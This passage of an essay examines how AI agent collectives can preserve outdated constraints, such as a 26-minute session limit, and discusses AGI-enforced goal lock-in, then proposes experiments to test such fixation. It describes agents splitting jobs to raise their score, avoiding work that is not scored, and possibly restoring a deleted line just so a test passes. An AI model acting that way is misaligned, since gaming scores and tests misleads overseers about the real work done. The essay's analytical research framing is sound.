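Then the supplier extends sessions to eight hours. The limit is no longer needed, but the agents keep splitting jobs. Some work can't be split, such as checking whether the whole eligibility program still matches the law. Agents seldom propose such work because it would never raise their score. The collective now behaves as though it prefers small jobs, although no person or agent chose this.

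If a developer deletes the line, the test fails, and the next agent may put the line back to make it pass. Deleting the test and the splitting tool as well wouldn't be enough, because four small jobs would still score more than one large one. The count of finished jobs is much closer to a goal than the 26-minute limit, which is only a means.

A better-run collective might avoid these problems. If the first agent had added the comment "sessions end after 30 minutes", a later agent could have compared it with the new limit, found the four places that depended on the old one, and changed them within minutes. The later agent could also have proposed a better score. But the results from *Repo2Skill-Evo* suggest that it might correct the script but overlook the instructions.

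### Goals that someone preserves on purpose

An older worry is that people will use AI to make their goals last. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought essay by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The essay argues that people could then build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

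Their argument begins with storage. People pass values on imperfectly, and written rules don't cover every new situation. An institution could instead store whole AI systems that hold the original values and ask them what to do. Digital error correction would keep the copies accurate. For example, suppose there are three copies, and each binary digit has a 1% chance of being wrong after a year. If the institution compares the copies every year and goes with the majority, a digit is lost only if at least two copies are wrong:

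3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

With five copies, the chance falls to about 0.001%. This assumes that the copies fail independently, which is one reason to store them far apart.

Stored values could still drift as AI systems learned from experience. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting a system in its original state for important decisions, or asking many systems with different experiences and taking a majority vote. A vote would remove random drift but not an error that all the systems shared. The institution would also have to survive attacks and disasters. Finnveden and colleagues think it could probably do so by keeping copies in many places and watching potential rivals, if it already had uncontested military and economic power.

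They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system the intended goals. William MacAskill makes a related argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, which looks for events this century whose effects on the quality of the future would last. His summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists AGI-enforced institutions as a possible mechanism, but he isn't very confident that such events will occur.

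*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) dissents, expecting advanced systems to change their own goals and software. It calls it "not terribly realistic" to make software components or guardrails immutable when such systems interact flexibly with people and other AI. The writer presents this as a strong feeling, not a result.

A deliberate institution would know its goal, keep it clearly stated, and check that its agents still followed it. The 26-minute limit lasts for almost the opposite reason, since the agency's agents keep splitting jobs because nobody has checked whether they still need to. Better records and easier tests would help the agency remove its limit, but would help a deliberate institution keep its goal. Evidence that agents leave old tools in place therefore doesn't support the idea that an institution could lock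 in a goal for millions of years, and old tools could do harm even if that kind of lock-in is doubtful.

An institution might preserve a scoring function without noticing that it contained an accidental threshold. Error correction would then protect the threshold just as it protects the rest of the function.

### Observations that would settle it

Researchers could test this by building the agency's collective. They would give two groups of agents the same script with a 26-minute limit, but record the reason for the limit for only one group. They would then extend the sessions, replace every agent, and let the new agents change any file. If the limit lasted through hundreds of sessions, new tools came to rely on it, and agents restored it after someone removed it, that would be evidence for fixation. If agents in both groups soon removed the limit from every file without being asked, that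 would be evidence against it. If only the group with the recorded reason did so, lost reasons would be an important cause of fixation.

The limit should also have a drawback for the group, such as the two minutes of rereading for each part. Otherwise agents might keep it because it did no harm.

To test whether a goal had become fixed, and not just a number, the researchers could tell the agents to start putting the longest-waiting job first, and let them rewrite the scoring function. Agents that kept choosing short jobs would be following the old goal through their tools, but if they rewrote the score and stopped splitting jobs, that would show the tools had little influence on them.

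Another group should start with the new goal and an empty tool library. If those agents also split everything into short jobs, the preference probably comes from the model, and deleting the old tools wouldn't remove it.
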